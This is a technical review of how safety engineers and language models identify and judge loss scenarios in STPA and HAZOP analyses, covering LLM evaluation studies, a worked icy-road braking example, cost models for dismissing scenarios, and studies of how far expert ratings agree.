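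The 98 per cent therefore reflects how the raters judged the scenarios more than how well the tool generated them. The raters rejected or marked down 11 of the unsafe control actions, so they were not accepting everything. They may have judged each scenario as a freestanding sentence, and a communication error can indeed stop a satellite from collecting data. Automation bias may also have contributed, but the study has no comparison that could reveal it. The procedure relies on engineers to remove wrong scenarios, yet here reviewers who knew the method let through all 22 that did not belong.

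The 44 per cent figure is not a fair measure of how often GPT-4o's scenarios are wrong, because the researchers put the unrelated hazards in the prompt, and a project team would normally list only its own. The researchers also acknowledge that the study is small and that the Handbook's examples may have been in the model's training data.

### How much the engineers contributed

In other studies, the result depended heavily on how much the engineers helped. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, whose journal version appeared in 2025, compared three ways of working with ChatGPT:

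- The experts send one short instruction, naming the system and the method, and receive an analysis.
- The experts consult ChatGPT repeatedly, but information flows in only one direction.
- The experts and ChatGPT exchange information in both directions throughout the analysis.

They applied these to a car's automatic emergency brake and to a system that adjusts electricity demand, using published analyses by human experts as the baseline. They found ChatGPT inadequate without expert intervention, but concluded that closer collaboration between the two may do better than experts alone. Their experiments stopped at unsafe control actions because the published analysis of the brake did, so the result doesn't extend to loss scenarios.

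Qi and colleagues also found that prompts tailored to STPA gave more relevant results, but these were more conservative and less comprehensive. Missing entries are harder to correct than irrelevant ones, because an engineer can quickly delete an irrelevant entry but has nothing to indicate that one is missing.

Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, tested ChatGPT and Gemini without help from experts. The models used STPA and the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, a method for analysing how normal variations in everyday work can combine to cause harm. Neither model applied systems thinking or followed up on its own earlier output. Failing to follow up is serious in STPA because each step builds on the last. A loss scenario that is no longer connected to an unsafe control action may describe a real fault without explaining how it leads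 to harm.

At the other extreme, Iyenghar (2025), in *Clever Hans in the Loop?*, reports complete agreement with the correct answers. She used ChatGPT to analyse the risks of motorised gates, autonomous transport vehicles, weaving machines and printing presses, and compared the results with established case studies. The agreement came after rounds of expert feedback. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unconscious cues from its questioners, and Iyenghar uses the name for models that produce correct-looking answers without solving the problem. Her own design could have a similar problem, because if experts keep correcting a draft until it is right, the final agreement reflects their knowledge and only the first draft shows what ChatGPT could do.

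Her study is better evidence that the arrangement is practical. The average ratings were 4.7 out of 5 for accuracy and 4.95 for time efficiency, and ChatGPT produced some additional scenarios and edge cases. But correcting a draft is easier when the answer is already known than when the draft is for a new machine that has no existing answer.

### Why the figures differ so much

*Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly that the choice of test matters, because it applied two tests to the same output. A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a method from the process industries in which a team works through a diagram of a plant and asks what would happen if, for example, a flow were too high, too low or absent. Lee and colleagues gave one piping diagram to GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama and Gemini, and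 compared the models' worksheets with one prepared by experts.

All four models scored above 86 per cent for similarity to the experts' worksheet, but only 19 to 37 per cent of their scenarios were semantically valid. Gemini produced the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet. At those validity rates, between 6 and 13 of the 34 would be valid.

An invented example shows how both results can be true. The sentences "High flow causes overpressure in the vessel" and "Low flow causes overpressure in the vessel" share six of their seven words. The study's similarity score is an F1 score, which combines the share of the output that matches the reference with the share of the reference that the output covers. If matches are counted word by word, both shares are 6/7 and the F1 score is 86 per cent, even though the sentences give opposite causes. Lee and colleagues' measure may be more refined than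 a word count, but any score based on resemblance can be high for a worksheet that uses the right words in the wrong places.

The studies are hard to compare for the same reason. Each reports a percentage, but of different things.

| Study | Model | What it produced | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diemert and Weber | ChatGPT (GPT-3) | 78 answers about water heaters | Answer contains some correct and useful text | 64% |
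| | | | Words that are correct and useful | 35% |
| Charalampidou and colleagues | GPT-4 | Unsafe control actions | No correction needed | About half |
| Raeisdanaei and colleagues | GPT-4o | 50 loss scenarios for aircraft brakes | Annotators call it correct and useful | 98% |
| Iyenghar | ChatGPT | Risk analyses of four machines | Agreement with case studies after expert feedback | Complete |
| Lee and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama, Gemini | HAZOP worksheets for one plant diagram | Similarity to an expert worksheet | Above 86% |
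| | | | Scenarios that are semantically valid | 19–37% |

An engineer deciding whether to dismiss a scenario needs to know whether it could happen, and none of these tests quite establishes that. "Useful" depends on the reader, and even an impossible scenario can be useful if it exposes a gap in the system's description. "Correct" may mean that a sentence follows the rules of STPA, or that it is true of some system. The autobrake scenario with stationary wheels on dry concrete is physically impossible, but it could pass most of these tests because it is well formed, concerns the right system and leads to a real hazard.

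Diemert and Weber came closest to testing feasibility, because they had to decide whether each command could overheat the water. They could do this because a water heater is simple enough for two people to work out its behaviour from a description. For an aircraft or a chemical plant, raters would need design data, tests or operating experience.

Two papers for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium also use criteria other than feasibility. In *AI-assisted HAZOP*, Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) combined several prompting techniques to analyse a portable water production system, and had system experts review the results for coverage, accuracy and usefulness. "Accuracy" could include feasibility, but only if the experts check the scenarios against the actual equipment as well as the text. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models*, Seldon (2025) compared model-written hazard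 analyses, safety goals and requirements with the work of experienced engineers, judging their relevance, completeness and compliance with safety principles. She concludes that the models are promising as aids to engineers but not as replacements.

Checking only the text of a scenario can miss technical details that don't fit together. For *From Checklists to Chatbots*, Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025) asked Claude Opus 4.1 for two nuclear accident scenarios in which a steam generator tube bursts, without giving it information about any particular plant. The scenarios were technically coherent and included realistic alarms and procedures, but Hildebrandt and Arigi noticed that two of the pressure settings, 1,865 and 585 pounds per square inch, might not belong to the same plant design. If so, each detail could be right for some reactor even though the scenario as a whole matched no existing one.

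The same model then used the scenarios to analyse how operators might err. Two experts in the analysis method reviewed the result and found that the model had skipped required steps and mixed in terms from other methods. An expert can catch these errors fairly easily because the method has a manual. But no manual lists which combinations of settings exist in real plants, so catching a composite reactor takes someone who knows the plant.

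### Results with models of 2026

GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-4o are far weaker than current models, so their error rates are a poor guide to what an engineer would get today. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence because it tested nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, although stronger models are now available.

The 3,000 cases come from real car projects and all concern one malfunction, in which the car produces drive force that nobody requested. Certified safety engineers wrote the original analyses. Each case gives details of the setting, such as the road, weather, speeds and nearby traffic. The model first describes what could happen and who is at risk, then rates the danger under ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard.

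The models were almost perfect at naming the people at risk, scoring between 0.95 and 1.0 out of 1 in most set-ups. They were much worse at describing the chain of events, the part that most resembles a loss scenario, where the best score was 0.20. Another language model scored each answer by comparing it with the engineers' version, and its scores agreed well with human experts' scores on a sample of 180 outputs. Wu and colleagues describe the models' accounts as plausible, which is compatible with a low score because an account can be plausible without matching the case.

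The low score of 0.20 may partly reflect missing information. In one example, the engineers' version has the car travelling downhill, while the model's version describes a "straight urban road" and lost credit for leaving out the context. The printed scenario gives an urban road, two speeds and a gap of 33 metres, but no slope. Unless the full record included one, the model did not have that information. The engineers who wrote the original knew about the slope, which illustrates what engineers contribute, but the missing detail makes the score a doubtful measure of the models' reasoning.

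The risk ratings are closer to a judgment of feasibility. Engineers rate how often the situation arises (exposure), how badly it could hurt someone (severity), and how easily the people involved could avoid the harm (controllability). A fixed table converts the three ratings into a safety level from A to D, with D the strictest, or "QM", which means ordinary quality management is enough.

The most accurate set-up, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B with a prompt that asked for written reasoning, chose the right level in 53.3 per cent of cases. GPT-5.5 was right in 41.5 per cent but had the best macro-F1 score, at only 0.261 out of 1. Macro-F1 gives rare levels as much weight as common ones. For controllability, a simple rule based on whether the car had a driver and how close the other road user was did better than 13 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. The models beat a similar rule for exposure,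 but the best score was only 0.318.

Some of these errors are overcautious and waste money and effort. In one case, a car is already slowing from 40 kilometres an hour when a pedestrian crosses 33 metres ahead. The engineers considered this fairly easy to control and assigned level B, but the model rated it hard to control, which led to level D. A driver who reacts within a second and brakes firmly at 7 metres per second squared would stop in about 20 metres, so the engineers' view is reasonable as long as the brakes can overcome the unwanted drive force.

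A wrong "QM" is more dangerous because it removes the special safety requirements, much like wrongly dismissing a scenario. Across the nine models, 14.9 per cent of the cases that engineers had placed at levels A to C were wrongly rated QM. When the prompt required the models to write out their reasoning first, the share rose to 41.0 per cent. For level C, the highest in the data, it rose from 10.8 to 39.2 per cent. Despite these higher error rates, an engineer might be more confident in a rating that comes with a written explanation.

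### Scenarios that the model leaves out

Most of these studies rate what a model wrote, so they reveal little about what it missed. Running the model several times and combining the results may help. *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, a 2026 paper, applies STPA to model-written hazard analysis. One hazard it lists is that engineers may treat the findings of a single run as stable when another run would have given different ones.

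*Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) develops this idea into an automated pipeline for STPA. It separates the search for items from their validation and uses voting in both stages. Its theoretical analysis shows that the chances of omissions and of invented items fall exponentially. For example, if a model misses a certain scenario in 30 per cent of runs and the runs are independent, the chance of missing it in all of five runs is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2 per cent. But combining runs also collects their mistakes. A false scenario that appears in 10 per cent of runs has a 41 per cent chance of appearing at least once in five, so the validation stage is necessary.

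Repeated runs help only with scenarios that the model sometimes produces. If the chance of missing a scenario is 1 in each run, the chance of missing it in all five runs is also 1. Validation is also limited because, as the title indicates, it aims for faithfulness to a single document. An item can pass by agreeing with the system's description, which is the weakest of the four meanings of "feasible". A scenario that depends on something the document omits, such as water on the runway, may never appear.

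*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar division of labour in applying STPA to an AI company's internal use of coding agents. One language model drafted candidate loss scenarios for each unsafe control action, and a separate instance grouped them into general types. The researchers warn that using language models this way can skew which scenarios people consider and does not guarantee full coverage, and they advise readers to treat the results as candidates.

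## Judging a single scenario and recording the decision

STPA's four steps end with writing the loss scenarios, so each project needs its own way of judging them. A careful reviewer writes the scenario as a chain of causes, lists the assumptions that should break the chain, and looks for evidence on each one before making and recording a decision. The order matters because a reviewer who decides first can usually find a reason for the decision.

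VTT's guide, Berger (2024), *STPA Guide*, contains a scenario that shows how this works. It concerns an imaginary driverless machine that carries goods around an industrial site. With its load, the machine weighs up to about 30 tonnes. It drives outdoors in Nordic weather at 20 to 30 kilometres an hour, on orders from a traffic and mission control system. In one of the guide's loss scenarios, the control system ignores conditions that lengthen the braking distance. (The machine and its surroundings are Berger's, but the distances, test results and site records used here to judge the scenario are illustrative.)

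### From a cause to a chain

Berger's entry is a single line that names a cause. To complete such an entry, Leveson and Thomas ask what the true state of the system is, what information the controller receives, and how it could receive that information given the true state. For an icy road, the answers produce this chain:

1. The road freezes overnight in the shade of a warehouse.
2. The site's weather station measures an air temperature of 2°C, so the control system still stores the road condition as normal.
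3. The control system sends the machine to its next stop at 30 kilometres an hour.
4. A worker steps onto the route, and the machine's sensors detect the worker 20 metres ahead.
5. The machine brakes, slides and hits the worker.

The third link is the unsafe control action, a drive command that does not suit the conditions. The chain involves no broken parts, and each link is specific enough for someone to check and perhaps find false.

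Some candidates fail at this stage, as the satellite faults that a language model proposed for an aircraft's wheel brakes would have.

### The assumptions that would have to fail

The designers of the machine presumably expected something to break this chain. Their assumptions might be:

- A: The stored road condition matches the real road.
- B: The control system lowers the speed whenever the stored condition is slippery.
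- C: The machine can stop within the distance at which it detects a person.
- D: Nobody is on the route while the machine is driving.

An accident of this kind requires A or B to fail, and C and D to fail as well. With ∨ for "or", that is

(¬A ∨ ¬B) ∧ ¬C ∧ ¬D

A reviewer can therefore dismiss the scenario by establishing C, D, or both A and B. If the evidence establishes none of these, the scenario stays.

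The four assumptions are not independent. Ice on the road invalidates assumption C, and the same cold night could also drain the batteries in the electronic tags that help the control system locate workers. Berger lists both a dead tag battery and a person without a tag among the causes of loss.

Designers often don't write such assumptions down. Leveson and Thomas suggest looking for them wherever a requirement contains a number, and in the known limitations of a design. Their example is TCAS, the system that warns airline pilots of a possible collision. It must work for two aircraft closing at up to 1,200 knots, a figure based on the assumption that neither flies faster than 600. It also relies on every aircraft carrying a working transponder, a radio device that reports its position to others, and gives no protection against an aircraft without one. A worker without a tag creates the same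 kind of gap in protection on the industrial site.

There is some evidence that STPA helps people find these assumptions. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes a project in which specialists from aviation authorities and NASA applied the method to real systems. They judged it stronger than current methods at identifying critical assumptions about software and human behaviour. Their judgement is partly opinion, and Thomas co-wrote the Handbook. But the participants also found real flaws that independent teams using existing methods had missed, which is harder to explain by enthusiasm for a new method.

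### Evidence on each assumption

Physics can settle C. A machine travelling at speed *v* that takes a time *t* to start braking, on a level road with coefficient of friction μ, needs a distance of

*d* = *vt* + *v*² / (2μ*g*)

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 30 kilometres an hour (8.3 metres per second) and with a delay of one second, the machine stops in about 13 metres on dry asphalt with μ = 0.7. On ice with μ = 0.1 it needs about 44 metres. Since it detects the worker at 20 metres, it will hit anyone who stays in its path whenever μ is below about 0.3. The machine's weight does not appear in the formula because a heavier machine has more momentum but also more grip. Weight matters when the brakes are the limiting factor, but on ice the limit is the road.

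The other assumptions need other kinds of evidence.

| Assumption | Evidence | Finding | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: stored condition matches the road | Test data | On 12 of 90 winter mornings, the road surface was frozen while the weather station read above zero | No |
| B: the system slows down when the stored condition is slippery | Software tests | The speed drops to 10 km/h every time | Yes |
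| C: the machine can stop in time | Physics | It needs 44 metres on ice and has 20 | No |
| D: nobody is on the route | Incident records | No collisions in two years | Not established |
| | Operators' accounts | Workers cut across the route when shifts change | No |

The evidence for B is the strongest in the table, but it doesn't rule out the scenario. The control system slows down correctly whenever it has stored the right road condition, and in this scenario it has stored the wrong one. A reviewer who saw only the software tests might write "system reduces speed on ice, tested" and dismiss the scenario.

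*Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* (Leveson, 2019) describes a real case of this mistake. The official risk assessment for a version of the Black Hawk helicopter rated the loss of displayed flight information as catastrophic but improbable. The only protections it included were duplicate hardware and rigorous software development, which cover some but not all of the ways the pilots could lose the information. Duplicate hardware protects against random failures, but both copies can share a design error. Rigorous development helps programmers meet the requirements, but it does not add requirements that were left out.

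The evidence on D shows why incident records and operators' accounts need different treatment. An empty incident record shows that the machine has not hit anyone, but people may still be crossing in front of it. One reliable account of workers crossing is enough to disprove the assumption, but accounts from ten operators who have never seen anyone cross would not prove it, because they may not have been there during shift changes.

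### Choosing an outcome

On this evidence the scenario is feasible. If nobody had compared the road surface with the weather station or asked the operators, the team should have marked the scenario "undecided" and treated it as feasible until someone did. The separate label is useful because it shows that evidence is missing and what kind would settle the question.

A change in the machine could justify a dismissal. Suppose its gearing physically limits it to 10 kilometres an hour. It would then stop in about 7 metres on the same ice, well within the 20 metres available, and C would hold on a level road. But on a slope of 10 per cent, gravity would cancel all the braking force available at a coefficient of 0.1, and the machine would not stop. The dismissal is therefore valid only for level routes.

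If software imposed the same speed limit, the scenario should stay on the list. Software can contain errors, and someone can change a setting, so the limit is a backup like the pilots' ability to brake by hand. The entry should read "feasible, controlled by a speed limit" so that the team knows it has to keep the limit working.

### What the record should contain

A dismissal needs a fuller record than a decision to keep a scenario. If a team wrongly keeps a scenario, the engineers who follow it up will probably notice, but nobody has a reason to look at a dismissed one again. For each assumption they want a project to monitor, Leveson and Thomas advise recording how and when someone will check it and what to do if it proves false. Applied to the slow machine, their advice would lead to a record like this:

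| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Scenario | The machine slides on ice and hits a worker (full chain attached) |
| Outcome | Dismissed |
| Reason | The gearing limits speed to 10 km/h, at which the machine stops in 7 metres on ice and detects people at 20 |
| Evidence | Gearbox drawings, braking test on ice, survey showing that the route is level |
| Decided by | Name and role of the engineer, with the date |
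| Reopen if | The motor, gearing, tyres or route changes, sensors detect people at less than 20 metres in snow or fog, or the machine slides further than expected |
| Next check | Before each winter |

An explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, shows why the last two rows matter. In 2014, operators were warming up a reactor with ethylbenzene after a maintenance stop. According to Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, everyone believed that ethylbenzene would not react with the catalyst and that a runaway reaction was therefore impossible. Scientific tests had originally supported this. But the composition of the catalyst changed over the years and nobody repeated the tests, even after similar incidents at other Shell sites. (The Handbook by Leveson and Thomas has what appears to be the same story, without the plant's name, and describes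 two earlier explosions. The 2026 paper mentions only incidents that did not end in one.)

The original dismissal at Moerdijk may well have been correct, but it needed a condition such as "test again if the composition of the catalyst changes", and someone responsible for noticing the change. Some assumptions are expected to hold only for a certain period. The designers of TCAS assumed a maximum traffic density of 0.3 aircraft per square nautical mile, which they expected traffic to reach by 1990 and not to exceed for 20 years.

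### Why the two errors differ in cost

Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a probability *p* that a scenario is feasible. Keeping the scenario costs *C*, the work of following it up, whether or not it turns out to be feasible. Dismissing it costs nothing if it is infeasible. If it is feasible, dismissing it costs *L*, the expected loss from leaving a feasible scenario unaddressed. The expected cost of dismissal is therefore *pL*, and it is better to keep the scenario whenever

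*pL* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*L*

*L* already allows for the chance that the accident never happens. If the loss from an accident would be equivalent to a million engineer-days and the accident has a 1 per cent chance of occurring during the system's life, *L* is 10,000. The separate probability *p* expresses the reviewer's uncertainty about whether the scenario can occur at all.

If following up a scenario takes two engineer-days and *L* is 10,000, the threshold is 2/10,000 = 0.0002, or one in 5,000. A reviewer who writes "unlikely" could easily mean one in a hundred. At that probability, dismissing the scenario saves two engineer-days but carries an expected loss of 100. The conclusion does not depend on a precise value of *L*, because even if *L* is a hundred times smaller, the threshold is only 2 per cent.

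The effort needed to follow up a scenario matters just as much. If follow-up requires a redesign that takes 500 engineer-days, the threshold rises to 5 per cent, and under the rule a team could drop a scenario with a 3 per cent chance of being feasible. The team should then record the scenario as an accepted risk, not as infeasible.

If the team would otherwise keep the scenario, a conclusive test saves the follow-up work *C* whenever the scenario proves infeasible. The test is therefore worth running if it takes less effort than (1 − *p*)*C*. With *p* = 0.3, that limit is 350 engineer-days for the large redesign but only 1.4 for the two-day follow-up. When the follow-up is short, the team should usually do it without testing first.

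The rule assumes that following up a feasible scenario prevents the loss. If follow-up succeeds only half the time, the benefit is halved and the threshold doubles to 0.0004, still far below what people usually mean by "unlikely".

### One reviewer and 320 scenarios

Take again the small system whose 20 commands could produce 320 loss scenarios. Suppose that 30 per cent of the scenarios are feasible, and that a single reviewer wrongly dismisses 5 per cent of those and wrongly keeps 20 per cent of the rest. These rates are illustrative, not measurements of any real reviewer. Rounded to whole scenarios, the result is:

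| | Kept | Dismissed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible | 91 | 5 | 96 |
| Not feasible | 45 | 179 | 224 |
| Total | 136 | 184 | 320 |

The reviewer is right about 270 of the 320 scenarios, and nine out of ten mistakes are on the cautious side. At two engineer-days each, the 45 false scenarios take 90 engineer-days, but the five lost ones lead to a loss of about 48,000 engineer-days if *L* is 10,000 for each. About 2.6 per cent of the dismissals are wrong, which is 130 times the threshold of 0.0002.

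On these figures, the team would do better to keep every scenario. The 184 dismissals save 368 engineer-days of follow-up, so they are worthwhile only if losing a real scenario does less harm, on average, than losing about 77 engineer-days. Many real scenarios may be that minor, or later tests may catch them, but a team can't assume this for scenarios in which people die.

Following up all 320 scenarios would take 640 engineer-days, roughly three years of one person's work, and a team under that pressure might do all of it badly. A better approach is to dismiss a scenario only when the evidence is decisive, as with the geared machine on a level road, and to keep any that merely seem improbable. Requiring a second reviewer to agree to every dismissal would also reduce the number of real scenarios dismissed, but the team would keep more false ones.

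### The dispute over likelihood

Berger reports that STPA can produce hundreds or thousands of results and has no built-in way to rank them. Analysts may be tempted to shorten such a list by removing the least likely scenarios first.

Leveson and Thomas leave likelihood out of the analysis. They write that accidents are very commonly caused by a technical factor that analysts identified during development but ruled out as sufficiently unlikely. They advise against ignoring scenarios because of formal probability calculations or informal estimates, but concede that following this advice may not be "politically possible" in some organisations.

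In her 2019 paper, Leveson argues that past data are a poor guide because new systems differ from old ones and people change how and where they use a system. People also tend to judge an event improbable when they can't easily think of a cause for it. She reports that an STPA analysis of the Black Hawk found realistic and relatively likely scenarios for every failure that the official assessment had dismissed as improbable. She also describes a new naval vessel that entered service on the basis of its official risk assessment, while an STPA analysis was ignored. Within two months, the vessel collided with a nuclear submarine. Leveson says the collision sounds like a scenario that the STPA analysis had identified.

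This evidence comes from the method's inventor, Leveson, who calls it anecdotal. It shows that estimates of likelihood have been badly wrong on real projects, but not how often, because she doesn't say how many of the scenarios that analysts dismissed as improbable never occurred.

She proposes instead to rank scenarios by the strength of the possible controls. The strongest controls eliminate the cause through design, and the next strongest reduce or control its occurrence. The third level detects the cause and limits its effects, and the weakest controls rely only on training and procedures. For the icy road, these might be a heated road surface, a surface temperature sensor linked to the speed limit, a system that detects wheel slip and stops the machine, and an instruction to the supervisor to check the forecast. Leveson goes further in 2026 by defining risk by the power of the controls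 instead of by probability and severity.

This ranking helps a team prioritize its work, but it does not show whether a scenario is feasible. A physically impossible scenario could still rank as poorly controlled, because engineers would have had no reason to build controls against it. Leveson's 2019 proposal also leaves some room for probability. She keeps a likelihood rating in the risk matrix but bases it on the strength of controls, and she accepts that engineers can calculate the effect of duplicate parts on some hardware failures.

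Berger ranks results with risk priority numbers instead. The analyst first scores each unsafe control action:

RPN(UCA) = severity × available time to respond × strength of knowledge

Each factor runs from 1 to 5. A high score means severe harm, little time to respond, or weak knowledge. The analyst drops the control actions with low scores, writes loss scenarios for the rest, and scores those:

RPN(scenario) = RPN(UCA) × likelihood × strength of knowledge about the scenario

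The highest possible score is 5⁵, or 3,125. The method sensibly gives a scenario a higher score when it is poorly understood, which a simple likelihood filter does not do. Likelihood also has limited influence, because the most probable scenario can score only five times as high as the least probable one if the other factors are equal.

The cut after the first formula is harder to defend. An unsafe control action that could kill someone but develops slowly and is well understood scores 5 × 1 × 1 = 5. Another that causes minor damage, with a 2 for each factor, scores 8. A cut-off between these scores would remove the potentially deadly action before anyone had written a scenario for it. Such scales only rank levels from low to high, so multiplying their numbers can produce rankings that nobody intended.

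Berger warns that system experts must be closely involved in deciding what to cut, and notes that the scoring shifts the workload more than it reduces it. It is safer to use the scores to decide which scenarios to examine first, as long as someone eventually examines the others.

The scope of SAE International's *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (SAE J3307, 2025) allows teams to use the standard towards risk assessments that a contract or regulator requires. According to the presentation at the MIT STAMP Workshop, the standard also has a separate appendix on "STPA and Risk Estimation". A team may therefore need a risk estimate for a scenario it has already judged feasible, but that does not justify using a low estimate to rule a scenario infeasible.

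ISO 21448, the car industry's standard for hazards that can arise without a malfunction, uses probability more directly. Yang, Di and colleagues explain in *Identifying Effective STPA Control Structures to Characterize SOTIF Areas 1,2,3, and 4* that a draft of the standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. Developers must reduce the probability of hazardous behaviour, in both known and unknown scenarios, until the remaining risk is acceptable. If they wrongly dismiss a hazardous scenario as infeasible, they place it among the known and harmless ones and no longer count it towards that risk.

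ISO 21448 suggests using STPA, but *Tailoring STPA for SOTIF Terminology Mapping and Methodological Extension* points out that STPA needs additions for this purpose, including a systematic search for triggering conditions. These are circumstances that set off hazardous behaviour, such as ice under a machine that drives too fast for icy ground.

Yang and colleagues also say that an analysis under the standard must capture "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Misuse can be foreseeable even if it is rare or prohibited. On the industrial site, a worker without a tag who takes a short cut across the route may be breaking a rule, and this may happen only a few times a year. Anyone who has watched a shift change could still foresee it, so neither the rule nor the low frequency is a reason to call the scenario infeasible.

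## How reliable engineers' own judgements of feasibility are

The error rates for the reviewer of 320 scenarios were invented. Real ones are hard to find because a team seldom learns whether a scenario it dismissed could have happened, unless it does happen. The available evidence is therefore indirect, and comes from research on expert judgement, studies of how much analysts agree, an audit of a real project and accident reports.

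### What experts know that other people do not

In *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, Rae and Alexander (2017) reviewed research from several disciplines to find out when experts' judgements of safety risk are valid. They considered whether an expert's advantage could come from private data, a general talent for forecasting, or an understanding of causes.

Major accidents are too rare to provide much data for engineers' judgements. Even where figures exist, experts have only a small advantage over lay people. In one study, insurance underwriters did only slightly better than lay people at estimating causes of death in the population, a subject they dealt with at work. When nobody knows the answer at the time of the estimate, experts are no more accurate than lay people, though they give narrower ranges.

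Experience doesn't fix this unless people find out how accurate their estimates were. An engineer who expects one failure in ten million hours would have to watch a single system for more than 1,100 years to observe that many hours. Large competitions have identified talented forecasters, but mostly on political questions. Past results are the only way to recognise such people, and few exist for rare accidents.

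Rae and Alexander find it plausible that experts deserve special standing on questions about causes, but "only for well understood local causal mechanisms". Their advantage should be greatest when a few physical laws from one field determine the answer, and smallest when it is unclear what the model should include.

This distinction divides the question of feasibility into parts. An engineer's answer deserves a lot of weight on whether a 30-tonne machine can stop within 20 metres on ice, because that is a question of mechanics. Engineering training is little help in predicting whether workers will cut across the machine's route, which depends on how people behave on that site. Deciding whether the combination is too unlikely to consider requires the kind of estimate for which Rae and Alexander found the least support.

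Experts also tend to give too much weight to whatever the description of a problem covers in most detail. If a file has 20 pages on the brakes and one paragraph on pedestrians, a reviewer would tend to give the brakes too much weight, although having so little information about pedestrians should make the reviewer less certain.

Combining several opinions usually helps, and Rae and Alexander found no evidence that elaborate mathematical methods do better than a simple average. Averaging lets errors in opposite directions offset each other, but it doesn't correct a mistake that everyone shares. Suppose three engineers estimate the machine's stopping distance on ice, and the true figure is 44 metres. If they say 30, 40 and 65 metres, they are wrong by 13 metres on average, but their mean of 45 is wrong by only one. If all three forget the ice and say 12, 13 and 17 metres, their mean of 14 is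 wrong by 30 metres, the same as their average error.

### How far analysts agree

When experts disagree, at least some of them are wrong. In *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)*, Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017) gave the same task to 12 people with experience of car safety assessments. Eight of them were specialists who had taken part in the international committee discussions on the car safety standard ISO 26262.

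The system was a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 kilometres an hour and no steering wheel or pedals. Three groups of four assessed two events: the pod driving into a pedestrian or cyclist, and the pod braking for no reason. In each 25-minute round, they rated both events for severity, exposure and controllability, then looked up the resulting safety level, from QM up to D. Most members changed tables after the first and third rounds. For the last two rounds, the researchers supplied rules that converted speeds, distances and similar quantities into ratings for severity and controllability.

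| Round | Rules supplied? | Pod hits a pedestrian or cyclist | Pod brakes for no reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | A, B, C | QM, A, B |
| 2 | No | QM, C, C | QM, A, A |
| 3 | Yes | Three different levels | Three different levels |
| 4 | Yes | Up to two levels apart | A, A, A |

In the two rounds without rules, the groups' levels matched in two of the 12 possible comparisons between groups. If each group had picked one of the five levels at random, 2.4 comparisons would have matched on average. The experts' levels were 1.3 apart on average, slightly closer than the 1.6 expected from random choices. Twelve comparisons are too few to support a general rate, but the spread matters in practice. In the second round, two groups wanted the second-strictest level for a pod that runs into people, while the third saw no need for special safety requirements.

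The unanimous A in the last round is less reassuring than it looks, because the groups reached it from different ratings. Two groups had rated the severity of the braking event S1 and the third had rated it S2, the next level up. In the standard's table, no single combination of exposure and controllability gives level A for both severities. The groups must therefore also have disagreed about exposure, controllability or both, which offset their disagreement about severity.

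The exposure ratings are the most relevant to feasibility, because they are estimates of how often the dangerous situation arises. Khastgir and colleagues wrote no rules for them, since they and a separate set of experts had concluded that exposure would almost certainly be the highest level. For the collision, the workshop groups differed more about exposure than about severity or controllability.

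The unfamiliar vehicle probably made agreement harder, because ISO 26262 defines controllability largely by what a driver can do, and the pod has no driver. But inconsistent ratings also occur in ordinary car projects. *Unique methodology to cluster and reuse the “Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment”* (2026) describes separate analyses of the same vehicle function that end in inconsistent risk ratings and even conflicting safety goals. Khastgir and colleagues also point out that companies have a commercial reason to prefer a lower level, since it makes development cheaper.

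When nine language models were tested on rating car hazards, Wu and colleagues counted the engineers' ratings as the correct answers. Given these results, a second team of engineers might have disagreed with the first in many of those cases, so some of the models' apparent errors may be ordinary disagreement.

An analyst's results can also change when they repeat an analysis. Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods*, tested STPA and two similar methods by comparing analysts' results with their own earlier results and with a reference set of risks. STPA identified the most risks, but all three methods showed only weak to moderate reliability and validity, with no statistically significant difference between the methods.

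Dallat and Salmon, in *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, studied one of the other two methods and found that individual participants did poorly but their pooled analyses did much better. They also asked subject matter experts to review the "false alarms", the predicted risks that were missing from the reference. Some of these may have been credible risks. A low score in such a study can therefore mean that the analyst was wrong or that the reference was incomplete, and there is no neutral list of feasible scenarios to determine which.

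### A talented team that did not follow the method

Most of these studies lasted hours or days, but Thomas and Young (2026), in *Quality Control for Real-World STPA*, a presentation at MIT in March, described a team that did no better with years to work. A government had paid for a multi-year STPA of an information system whose failure would have serious consequences. The engineers were highly educated, experienced and talented, but the project was not producing what its sponsor expected. An influential insider who knew STPA helped bring about an audit to inform a decision on whether to proceed, change course or pause.

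The auditors examined the team's control structures, hazards, unsafe control actions and scenarios, and interviewed the team, the programme office and neighbouring teams. They then scored the work on 70 items from SAE J3307, the cross-industry standard for STPA.

| Score | Meaning | Items |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not addressed | 57 |
| 1 | Partially addressed | 10 |
| 2 | Mostly addressed | 1 |
| 3 | Fully addressed | 0 |
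| – | Not applicable | 2 |

The team scored 12 points out of a possible 204. It had used STPA's vocabulary but had not carried out most of the activities that the standard requires. Thomas and Young name three causes: the team had no experienced facilitator to control scope, pace and quality; no formal training in STPA; and no plan for reviews, participation and quality assurance.

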